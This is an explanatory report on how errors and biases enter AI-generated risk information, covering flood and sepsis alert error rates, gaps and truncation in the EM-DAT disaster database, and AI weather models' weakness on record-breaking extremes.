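# Errors and biases in AI-generated risk information

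## What is AI-generated risk information, and where can errors enter it?

Risk information is any statement that people use to judge how likely a danger is, how severe it could be or where it will strike. Examples include weather forecasts, patients' risk scores, maps of damaged buildings, public alerts and intelligence assessments. Forecasters, doctors and analysts have long produced such statements with physical models, statistics and their own judgement. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many of them, mostly through machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Gaps and distortions in those examples can therefore cause errors in the output, and people may act on these errors before anyone notices.

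### Predictions, classifications and text

A prediction concerns something that has not happened yet. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, describe a Google model that uses rainfall data, weather forecasts and terrain data to estimate whether a flash flood is likely in a given 20-by-20-kilometre square within the next 24 hours. Hospitals use predictions about individual patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025, according to the company.

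A classification sorts something that already exists into categories. The standard example in disaster work is the damage map. According to the World Bank's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management*, software can compare aerial or satellite images from before and after a disaster and estimate how badly each building was damaged.

Risk information in the form of text comes from language models, such as those behind chatbots, which are trained on text to produce text. They can draft a public alert or condense field reports into an intelligence summary. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that experts from European science academies wrote for the European Commission, lists situation reports and crisis chatbots among the uses of language models. A written summary often describes how likely an event is without giving a number that a reader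 could later compare with what happened.

### From the event to the decision

People record dangerous events and gather the records into a data set. A model learns from the data set and produces an output, which a person checks before someone decides what to do about the danger. Google's flood forecasts show how errors enter during this process.

Errors can enter at the start, because nobody may observe the event. Gauges measure the water level in rivers, but a flash flood can fill a street far from the nearest gauge. Google's team therefore turned to news reports, which introduced *source bias*, a systematic difference between what happened and what the data show, caused by who or what does the reporting. The *reporting rate*, the share of real events that reaches the data, can differ by place, group or time. News reports are denser in cities, which is why Zlydenko and Cohen's model covers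 urban areas first. The problem existed before the current systems. In *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning*, Soden, Wageanar and colleagues (2019) warned that all disaster data are incomplete, and that people too often measure what they can instead of what matters most.

Turning records into a data set introduces further errors. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Gemini, Google's language model, extracted 2.6 million flood events from news reports in 80 languages. Gemini had to distinguish actual floods from flood warnings, work out which date "last Tuesday" meant and identify the neighbourhood. Manual reviews found that 60% of the extracted events were right in both place and time, and 82% were close enough for practical use. If the reviewed events are typical, about 470,000 entries are not accurate enough for practical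 use.

Data sets also have gaps, and some are much easier to see than others. A *missing field* is a blank in a recorded case, such as a flood with a date and a place but no figure for the economic loss. With *censoring*, the case is recorded, but the data show only that its value lies beyond some limit. For example, a gauge whose scale ends at five metres records a seven-metre flood as "five metres or more". With *truncation*, cases below or above some limit are absent altogether. If an archive includes only large floods, an analyst will find no blank cell or capped number to show that small ones are missing. Disaster databases have all three kinds of gap.

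Researchers do not always distinguish censoring from truncation. Wong and colleagues use "left-censored" for sepsis scores that they excluded, on Epic's recommendation, for patients in their first hour who had no blood count yet. The study therefore left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system. This is truncation, because the accuracy figures do not cover some of the patients who were septic soonest after arrival.

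A model then learns whatever patterns the data set contains, including accidental ones. It has the least relevant data for an *out-of-distribution event*, one unlike anything in the data it learned from. The same problem occurs on a small scale in damage maps. According to SAPEA, their quality drops when a model trained on one region or type of building is used on another.

The output may also express too much or too little confidence. A forecast is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Weather services often derive these probabilities from an *ensemble forecast*, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points or model versions. If 15 of 50 runs produce a flood, the first estimate of its probability is 30%, and the spread of the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. SAPEA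 warns that current AI models tend to be overconfident, especially when they are wrong. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

The person who checks the output may accept it instead of searching for evidence themselves. Experiments have documented this tendency, known as *automation bias*. How much a check can achieve depends partly on how human oversight is arranged. SAPEA distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each action ("human in the loop"), systems that act within set limits while a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"), and systems without routine oversight ("out of the loop"). Even the strictest arrangement works only if the person can understand and question the advice. To do so, they need its *provenance*, the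 record of where the information came from, when it was made and what was done to it. For an entry in Google's flood data, this would include the news report from which the entry was derived.

Finally, decision-makers may give an alarm more weight than it deserves. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that prepares a major response to a predicted flood that never comes. The model had predicted 10 large-scale floods over a period when only 3 occurred, but its evaluation had left out the false alarms.

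### Misses and false alarms

A *miss*, or false negative, is a real danger that the system doesn't warn about. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a warning when there is no real danger. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90 of the dangerous cases, misses 10, and raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 safe cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
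| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The system catches 90% of the dangers and wrongly flags only 5% of the safe cases. Yet most of its alarms are false:

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

False alarms outnumber correct ones because dangerous cases are so rare that 5% of the safe cases is more than 90% of the dangerous ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were dangerous, the same system would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

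The share of dangers caught (90%) is called recall, sensitivity or probability of detection, and the share of alarms that are real (15%) is called precision or positive predictive value. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses their complements, the miss rate (10% here) and the false alarm ratio (85%). The 495 false alarms make up 85% of all alarms but only 5% of safe cases, so a reader who sees only one of these figures can be misled. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because it is 95% in this example but would be 99% for a system that never raised an alarm.

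Reviewers who check only the alarms can, with enough time, remove all 495 false ones. The ten missed dangers are among the 9,415 cases without an alarm, about one in every 940, which the reviewers have no reason to check. After a perfect review, all 90 alarms left on the list are real dangers, but ten people, houses or valleys still have no warning.

Figures from real hospitals are close to the invented ones. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) checked the second Epic model's scores against 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. Clinicians could not see the scores at the time. Only 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every true one, and in 38% of sepsis cases no alert came before onset. When the team judged the predictions hour by hour instead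 of once per stay, the ratio rose to 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases in each of four health systems, and between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

The same arithmetic applies to flood models. *Hapi* (2026) presents a model that, three days ahead, catches only about 21% of floods of a size expected once in 100 years. Only about 21% of its alarms for such floods are right. A model with few false alarms is not necessarily skilful. *AIFL* (2026) reports that 85% to 100% of its river model's flood alarms are right, and links this to the model's tendency to underestimate peaks, which makes alarms rare.

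Gaps in the records also inflate the count of false alarms. When no newspaper reports a flood, a correct alert for it counts as a false alarm. Zlydenko and Cohen describe an audit of 100 alerts per continent in which many supposed false alarms turned out to be real floods. They estimate that US National Weather Service warnings catch 22% of flash floods and are right 44% of the time, but note that the 44% is probably too low for the same reason.

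### How long a check takes and how long a decision can wait

Suppose a reviewer in the invented example needs five minutes to check each alarm. Checking all 585 alarms then takes almost 49 hours, and a planner choosing which buildings to reinforce next year has time for that. If the decision is due within two hours, one reviewer can check only 24 alarms. Checking them all would take 25 reviewers, and checking the cases without an alarm would take nearly 400 more.

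The time available to act on a warning can be a few hours or less. Flash floods typically occur within six hours of heavy rain. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, half of the correct sepsis alerts came two hours or less before onset, and a quarter came 45 minutes or less before. The median lead time in Wong and colleagues' four health systems ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours. Checking an alert uses up some of that time. If checks take longer than a decision can wait, an organisation has to decide beforehand which alarms it will act on unchecked, and the system's error rates then matter far more.

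### Where crisis services use AI

The SAPEA review is the broadest recent overview of AI in disaster work. A small working group completed it in under six months at the request of the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre. The review draws on published research and reports and does not rank individual products. The uses it lists include wildfire prediction, crowd monitoring, damage detection, evacuation routes, debris removal, situation reports, public chatbots and training exercises.

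According to the review, AI performs best on hazards that recur often and produce plenty of standardised data, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. Its examples are environmental monitoring, early warning, damage assessment from satellite images and the processing of social media. For most of these tasks, people can compare the output with what happened. They cannot do this for estimates of a community's vulnerability, because there is no measurement to test them against, so they cannot count misses and false alarms. The review cites a comparison in Burkina Faso in which two methods used the same data sets, yet many districts that one method ranked as most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other.

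The review advises against using AI in four situations: moral decisions that trade one group's interests against another's, decisions that depend on local knowledge, new kinds of crisis for which there is no training data, and building trust between people and institutions. The advice on new crises is the hardest to follow, because people may not know at first that a crisis is new. The review also mentions progress in forecasting rare tropical cyclones, so it does not treat this limit on AI as fixed. It is more tentative about language models. It found little research on their use in crises and relies on general findings, chiefly that they produce plausible but false statements and need constant fact-checking.

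The review relies on human judgement as its main safeguard throughout, but it has little evidence on this point. It reports that human checks are not consistently built into crisis tools or tested under stress, and it found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks require. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists the recommendations that followed, including a formal technical assessment of the risks and an inventory of the AI tools that national agencies may already be using.

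## What is missing from the records that risk models learn from?

Researchers who model disaster losses often start from the Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. By August 2024 it held records of more than 26,700 disasters since 1900, according to *EM-DAT* (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025), a description of the database by its maintainers. The US Geological Survey calibrated its system for estimating earthquake losses partly on EM-DAT data. The INFORM Risk Index, which compares countries' risk of humanitarian crises, also uses EM-DAT. United Nations agencies and the European Commission use INFORM to help allocate aid, according to the disaster researcher Matheus de Souza in In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*. A gap in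 EM-DAT can therefore affect both loss estimates and aid decisions.

### How a disaster enters EM-DAT

According to EM-DAT's *Protocols*, an event must meet at least one of these criteria:

- at least 10 people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a declaration of emergency or a call for international assistance

The criteria leave out small disasters. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of a village of 90 people that loses nine of them to a lightning strike and copes with help from nearby. That is a tenth of the village, but nine deaths are too few to qualify, and the village doesn't have 100 people who could count as affected. The criteria also depend on what officials report. In Development notes that a government can keep a deadlier disaster out of the data by admitting to only nine deaths.

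At least two sources must also confirm the event. CRED's staff check a fixed list of news agencies, reinsurers, aid organisations and public bodies, then search the internet for more. Agence France-Presse provided figures for 9,366 entries between 2000 and 2023, three times as many as any other source. The two-source rule protects the database from rumours and one reporter's mistake, but it also keeps out a real flood that only one local newspaper covered, even if it killed as many people as a flood that was included.

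Staff sometimes have to turn words into numbers. If a report gives only "thousands affected", they enter 2,000, the smallest number that fits. The true number may be higher, but the table doesn't mark the entry as a minimum, so a model treats it the same as an actual count.

### Disasters without a loss figure

Missing fields are the easiest gap to measure. Bhandari (2021), in *Missing data on economic losses variables from EM-DAT*, examined 13,862 entries for 2000–2020 and found that 11,143 of them, or 80%, had no figure for economic loss. In Africa, 95.44% of entries had no figure, leaving fewer than 5% with one. This is probably the source of the 4% that In Development gives.

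Other counts give smaller gaps. *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters* (Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf, 2022) covers only natural hazards between 1990 and 2020. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?*, as republished by Big Think, reports that 13% of African disasters in 2000–2019 had a loss figure.

| Count | Disasters | Years | No figure for economic loss |
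|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari | all types, world | 2000–2020 | 80% |
| Bhandari | all types, Africa | 2000–2020 | 95% |
| Jones and colleagues | natural hazards, world | 1990–2020 | 41.5% |
| Our World in Data | Africa | 2000–2019 | 87% |

Bhandari's count includes transport accidents and epidemics, for which EM-DAT rarely has a loss estimate. This explains only part of the difference between his share of missing estimates and that of Jones and colleagues, because even storms and other weather disasters, the most complete group in his breakdown, lack a figure in 55% of cases. Jones and colleagues found that blanks became more likely after 2002, so including the 1990s probably lowers their overall share, but some of the difference remains unexplained. The "80%" figure can mislead when quoted without mentioning that it covers far more than floods and earthquakes.

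Jones and colleagues found that loss figures were missing more often for lower-income countries, for deadlier disasters, and for slow ones such as droughts. Numbers of dead and affected people, however, were more complete for lower-income countries. This is probably because aid depends heavily on these numbers, which gives governments a motive to report them. Total deaths were missing for only 1.3% of disasters.

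Values are missing more often for poorer countries, so deleting incomplete rows not only shrinks the sample but also tilts it towards richer countries. A model trained on that sample learns mostly what disasters cost in those countries. Jones and colleagues found that eight of the 20 most-cited studies using EM-DAT did not mention missing data. Another of the 20 replaced blanks with zeros, which treats losses that nobody had estimated as if they had not occurred.

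### 97 disasters or 19,000

One way to find disasters missing from EM-DAT is to compare it with DesInventar, a system in which countries build their own disaster inventories. For Colombia between 1971 and 2002, *In Development* reports 97 disasters in EM-DAT and more than 19,000 in DesInventar.

EM-DAT and DesInventar count different things, so the difference in their totals does not show that EM-DAT missed 99.5% of Colombia's disasters. DesInventar has no common threshold for inclusion, and only a small percentage of its Colombian events would meet EM-DAT's criteria. It also records losses by administrative unit, so a flood that crosses ten municipalities can produce ten records, while EM-DAT has one entry for each disaster in each country. To measure EM-DAT's reporting rate, an analyst would have to merge DesInventar records of the same event, then keep only the events that meet EM-DAT's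 criteria.

Together, the small events caused more than $1.65 billion in damage, about seven times the losses from the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, one of Colombia's deadliest disasters. A ministry that used only EM-DAT to budget for road and house repairs would badly underestimate its costs. However, DesInventar is a poor basis for comparing countries because its quality depends on how well each government keeps records. Peru's inventory relies on a single source that covers the area around Lima far better than remote regions. Some comparisons found that for most events in both databases, the damage figures differed by more than 20%.

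### Deaths that come later

A record can have no missing entries and still be far too low. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government first reported 64 deaths, a figure that covered people the storm had killed directly. Many more died over the following months as power cuts closed hospitals and medical supplies ran out. A year later, a study commissioned by the government put the toll at 2,975, about 46 times the first count.

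The researchers estimated excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal number for the period. This estimate includes patients who died because a clinic had no electricity, even if their death certificates don't mention the hurricane. It requires a reliable register of deaths and an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. A model trained on the first count would treat 64 as the full death toll of such a storm.

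The timing of EM-DAT's reviews makes corrections harder. Under the current schedule, staff review each year's disasters the following January and February, which for Maria would have been months before the new figure came out. Later changes depend on updated sources or occasional reviews of particular topics.

Heatwaves have the same problem in a more extreme form, because researchers often measure their toll only as excess mortality. Delforge and colleagues point out that this is difficult to estimate where a country doesn't register deaths. Without an estimate, a heatwave may never reach the threshold of ten deaths and may be left out of the records entirely. *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved* (Speybroeck, Noy and colleagues, 2026) lists heatwaves, indirect deaths and small or slow disasters as the hardest to capture.

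### What a threshold does to the numbers

An invented example shows how truncation distorts both the number of disasters and their severity. Suppose a country has 1,000 floods, and the deaths per flood follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5. Most floods then kill few people, and higher tolls are steadily rarer. A database keeps only floods with at least 10 deaths. If F(c) is the share of floods with fewer than c deaths, the share that remains is

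1 − F(10) = e^(−10/5) = e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

The database therefore contains about 135 floods, with a mean of 15 deaths. In an exponential distribution, the average excess above any threshold equals the original mean, so floods with at least 10 deaths exceed 10 by 5 on average.

| | All floods | Floods in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | about 135 |
| Deaths | 5,000 | about 2,030 (41%) |
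| Mean deaths per flood | 5 | 15 |

An analyst who takes the 135 floods for the full set underestimates how often floods happen by a factor of seven and overestimates how deadly they are by a factor of three. An exponential distribution with a mean of 15 deaths gives a flood a 13.5% chance of killing 30 or more people, but the real chance is 0.25%.

If the analyst knows the threshold, a standard correction recovers the true mean. Let θ be the unknown mean, so that the density of deaths is f(x) = (1/θ)e^(−x/θ). The database contains only values of at least c, so the density of a recorded value is

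f(x) / (1 − F(c)) = (1/θ) e^(−(x−c)/θ)

Dividing by 1 − F(c) makes the probabilities of all recordable values add up to 1. For n recorded floods with deaths x₁ to xₙ, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(θ) = −n log θ − Σ(xᵢ − c)/θ

This is largest when θ equals the recorded mean minus the threshold, or 15 − 10 = 5. The analyst can then estimate the number of floods as 135 / e^(−2) ≈ 1,000.

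The second estimate is uncertain even under these ideal conditions. With 135 floods, the standard error of the mean is about 0.43, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4.2 to 5.8, which corresponds to about 750 to 1,500 floods.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the database includes every event above the threshold and none below it. Suppose a second province has the same 1,000 floods, but its floods reach two sources only if they kill at least 20 people. The database then holds about 18 of them, with a mean of 25 deaths. An analyst who still uses a threshold of 10 estimates the mean for all floods as 25 − 10 = 15 deaths and infers that there were about 36 floods. Poor reporting therefore makes the province appear to have very few floods, and unusually deadly ones.

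A more general formula replaces the sharp threshold with a reporting rate r(x), the chance that an event with x deaths enters the database:

recorded density = f(x) r(x) / ∫ f(u) r(u) du

From the records alone, an analyst can estimate only the product of f, the frequency of small floods, and r, the share of them that gets reported. Many small floods with poor reporting can produce the same data as few small floods with good reporting, so the analyst needs outside evidence about r.

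EM-DAT has no sharp threshold for deaths, since a flood with three deaths and 150 people affected is included. Reporting has also changed over time. Delforge and colleagues cite studies that attribute much of the rise in recorded disasters between the 1960s and the 2000s to better reporting of events with few deaths. For this reason, Our World in Data warns against reading EM-DAT's counts as a four- or fivefold increase in actual disasters. Reporting could now decline, because EM-DAT lost its core funding in early 2025, when the US government dismantled its development agency, USAID. An open letter, *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* (2026), warned that the database could close. If fewer staff record fewer events, models trained on later records could treat the decline as a drop in actual disasters.

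The correction also fails if the analyst picks the wrong distribution. Suppose deaths follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 2, in which the share of floods with at least x deaths is (2/x)³. Floods with at least 10 deaths still have a mean of 15, so the formula above still returns 5. But only 0.8% of floods pass the threshold, so 135 recorded floods imply almost 17,000 in total, compared with 1,000 under the exponential distribution. The analyst can barely tell from the records which distribution is right, because two or three of the 135 floods should have 30 or more deaths under the exponential and five under the Pareto. The estimated number of unseen floods therefore depends almost entirely on the analyst's assumption.

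Road-safety researchers have used a related correction on real data. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) deals with rear-end collisions that damage only property, which many drivers never report. The method fits a distribution to the change in speed during recorded crashes and fills in the part that seems to be missing. It added about 3.8 million crashes, or 77% of the estimated total. An earlier estimate for property-damage crashes in general was 60%, which would mean only about 1.7 million missing crashes for the same number of recorded ones. The higher figure is plausible because drivers often ignore minor bumps, but the method is valid only if the missing crashes follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

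### What the gaps do to models and tests

Truncation by impact also affects models that link weather to harm, because the weather behind recorded disasters can differ between regions. In *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,061 climate-related disasters from EM-DAT. They estimated that the risk of dying in a storm was 8.2 times higher in the least developed regions than in the most developed ones, with a wide confidence interval of 2.2 to 23. Recorded disasters in more developed regions involved more intense weather on average, which suggests that it takes a stronger hazard to cause a disaster there.

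The EM-DAT disaster database doesn't include storms that cause no harm. A model trained only on its entries can therefore learn how severe disasters are, but not how often a storm of a given strength causes one. Learning that also requires data on the harmless storms, which appear only in weather records.

In *TailWeather*, Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) tested how much of the world the disaster database EM-DAT covers. They used a reconstruction of past weather to label heatwaves, cold waves, heavy rain, extreme wind and drought on a global grid, then compared the labels with EM-DAT for 1996–2023. They counted a grid cell as covered for a hazard if EM-DAT recorded at least five disaster days there, which a single disaster could supply. EM-DAT covered none of the five hazards on 39.1% of land, and all five on only 4.7%.

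Their land area includes ice sheets, so the share of people is more informative. EM-DAT has too few records for at least one hazard in the places where 80.5% of people live. That is still a loose measure, because a place can have good flood records and fail only on cold waves. More importantly, the gaps generally don't indicate calmer weather. For four of the five hazards, extremes were at least as common in the areas that failed the test. A developer who treats every place without an entry as safe would teach the model that these areas face little danger.

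The choice of record also affects which forecasting system looks best. Liu and colleagues scored six systems on extreme wind, once against the weather labels and once against recorded disasters, and the two rankings differed. This doesn't prove that missing entries caused the difference, since damage also depends on what is in the wind's path.

Satellites offer a more direct check on floods. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) compared Italy's damage register with satellite images, province by province and flood by flood. The register had a damage record in only 22.5% of the cases where satellites detected water. Some of that water may have covered empty fields, so the true reporting rate for damage could be higher. But in places where the register had no loss, spending on emergency public works rose with the amount of runoff, which suggests that some damage went unrecorded. The study therefore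 treats all its loss figures as minimum values.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate such distortions. It draws on SHELDUS, a database of disaster losses in US counties, and compares counties that are physically similar but seem to differ in how they report damage. The estimated reporting bias was largest for floods, followed by tornadoes, and smaller for hurricanes and wildfires. The true losses are unknown, so nobody can check these estimates directly.

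A gap in one database can also enter a model by two routes. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) feeds its models monthly counts of floods, storms and droughts derived from EM-DAT, along with the INFORM index, which also draws on EM-DAT. The study trains one set of models on complete observations and another on observations with up to 20% of their values missing. This addresses missing values, but an unrecorded flood instead lowers the monthly count, often to zero, so the observation looks complete.

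### Filling in the blanks

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest method inserts the average of the known values, which hides the uncertainty. Jones and colleagues recommend methods such as multiple imputation, which creates several completed versions of the data set. The differences between these versions show how much the result depends on the missing values.

Any such method needs an assumption about why values are missing. If poor countries leave out losses more often, but the missing losses are otherwise similar to the recorded ones, an analyst can correct for income. If governments leave out losses because they are embarrassingly large, the recorded losses are a poor guide to the missing ones, and an analyst can't detect this from the data alone. Analysts can only repeat the calculation under different assumptions. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact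 Modelling* (2024) chooses an assumption separately for each earthquake. If officials seem to have listed only the regions with losses, the model treats losses in the other regions as zero. If the gaps look random, it keeps the regional figures as they are. If the reason for the gaps is unclear, it drops the regional figures.

Imputation, which fills in missing answers with estimates, can be accurate on average and still be biased for the people most at risk. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tested several imputation methods on a survey about disaster preparedness. The overall error of missForest, a standard method, was competitive with that of the others. But when whole blocks of answers were missing, as happens when people are displaced, missForest produced the largest bias for respondents with several vulnerabilities. A method that used language models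 and matched each person with similar respondents reduced this bias. The study recommends routinely reporting errors separately for each group.

Many poorer countries have no data from before a disaster, either because nobody collected them or because the disaster destroyed them, according to ESCoE's *Can Artificial Intelligence fill the data gaps in disaster contexts?* The study it describes, *Machine learning for estimating catastrophic health spending*, predicts what Indonesian households would have spent on health without the 2004 tsunami. It estimates that, without targeted aid, the share of households with catastrophic health spending would have risen from 4.5% to 29.4%. The model was right more than 70% of the time in tests, but there is no record of the households' actual earlier spending to check the result against.

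Language models can fill in other fields. EM-DAT describes locations in free text, and staff had manually assigned areas to only 8,402 of the 15,404 such records from 2000–2024. *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to turn the text into areas on a map, and tests the results against the manual entries. The mapped areas make it easier to match disasters with weather data, but they don't show how the deaths and losses were distributed, because EM-DAT gives one total for each disaster and country.

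Filling in missing fields in a database can't add a disaster that has no entry. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Part 2 Impact of Extreme Events on Agriculture and their Measurement* modelled farm losses from 1991 to 2023 because consistent records of actual losses were lacking. Its list of disasters came from the EM-DAT database, so a drought missing from EM-DAT adds nothing to the estimate, even if it ruined many harvests.

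AI can also search for the missing events. PreventionWeb describes a data set of more than 3,000 disasters that an AI tool compiled from news reports, partly to correct the usual focus on rich countries and sudden events. The disasters account for about 80% of the economic losses in EM-DAT over the same years. This figure is weak evidence of how well the data set covers small disasters, or the many EM-DAT entries that have no loss figure. Delforge and colleagues expect AI to help find events and extract data from text, but warn that careless use could amplify existing biases in disaster databases.

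## Can a model warn of an event larger than any it has seen?

Entry thresholds keep small disasters out of the records. The largest events are often missing for a simpler reason, which is that the records are short. Several AI weather models learned from the 37 years between 1979 and 2015. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that it never happened in that period is

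0.99^37 ≈ 69%

For a once-in-1,000-years event the chance is 96%. The data are then truncated from above, at the largest event that happened to occur.

Unprecedented events are not especially rare. In a stable climate, a place with 37 years of data has a 1 in 38 chance of setting a new record the next year, because the highest of the 38 yearly values is equally likely to occur in any year. Warming has made heat records over land several times more frequent than they would be in a stable climate, according to research cited in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026).

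### How an AI model learns the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and calculates the next state with equations for motion, heat and moisture. These equations work the same way whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. AI weather models instead learn from examples, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model.

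FourCastNet, a model from the chip maker Nvidia, is typical. Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t, described by 20 variables such as wind and temperature on a global grid. The model calculates the state six hours later as

x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

Here M is a neural network and θ is the set of its adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the network's result with the ERA5 state for that time and changes θ to reduce the error, repeating this over tens of thousands of examples. A five-day forecast applies M 20 times, each time starting from the previous result. Nobody programs in how a storm gains strength, so θ captures whatever patterns are in the examples.

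Those regularities might be general. A network could learn from weak storms how warm seas lower the pressure, and the same relation might then hold for stronger storms. But it could also learn a relation that works only within the range of its examples. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test on a far simpler system, the three equations known as Lorenz-63. A neural network trained on the system's full range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly on the missing part.

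### Training a model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the same kind of test on real weather. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Since a model can't be tested on storms that haven't happened, the team deleted known storms from the training data so that they would be new to the model.

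Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, have low pressure at their centre, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. The team deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. The team also used other training sets for comparison.

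| Training set | What the team left out |
|---|---|
| Full | nothing |
| noTC | all samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa |
| Rand | equally many samples, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| noWP | samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

For each set, the team trained five versions of FourCastNet, 25 in all, starting from different random values of θ. Training each version took about a week on four graphics processors. The team then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defining Category 5 as pressure in ERA5 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Every version forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each training set produced 255 forecasts per storm.

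One of the storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The Full and Rand versions predicted this fairly well, though about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all their forecasts. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note in SIAM News that it dropped to 960 hPa in ERA5. The noTC version predicted a moderate Category 3 storm while Lee was developing into a Category 5. All 255 of its forecasts had Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, and in none did the pressure fall below 980 hPa within five days.

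The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the noTC versions had some skill for about a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa. When the storm was already below that pressure at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The noTC versions predicted tracks about as well as the Full versions did, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and such winds are not rare.

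Nothing in the output revealed the error. The noTC versions scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, because a few extreme storms hardly affect an average. The spread of the forecasts would not have helped with Lee either, because 255 forecasts agreed that the storm would stay well below its actual strength.

The Rand versions also had a quarter fewer samples and did as well as the Full ones, which rules out a simple shortage of data. The noTC training data also included examples of low pressure, from many storms outside the tropics that fell below 988 hPa. But these examples were of little use for forecasting tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while the storms outside the tropics draw it from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere and have a looser link between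 low pressure and strong wind.

Removing strong storms from a single ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The noWP and noNA versions predicted that every tested storm in their missing basin would strengthen, and for many storms they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. In three of 13 Western Pacific storms, the noWP versions did about as well as the Full ones. They did worse overall, possibly because they had learned from fewer strong storms, since the Western Pacific accounts for about half of those that the team removed for noTC. FourCastNet had evidently learned something about strong cyclones that it could apply in another ocean.

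The experiment covers one hazard and one model, which Sun and colleagues chose because it was publicly available and took little computing power to train. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limit because they learn in the same way, but they call this speculation. Models in current use have trained on Category 5 storms, whereas the experiment removed everything from Category 3 upwards from the training data. This put the Category 5 storms far outside what the model had seen, so the experiment cannot show how a model would handle a storm slightly stronger than the strongest in its training data.

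### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Another approach is to test how existing models forecast real records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using ERA5 for 1979–2017. Over land in 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break the record in many cells and on several days, so these are not counts of separate events.

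One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast, HRES. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and usually underestimated heat and wind that exceeded the old maximum. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts.

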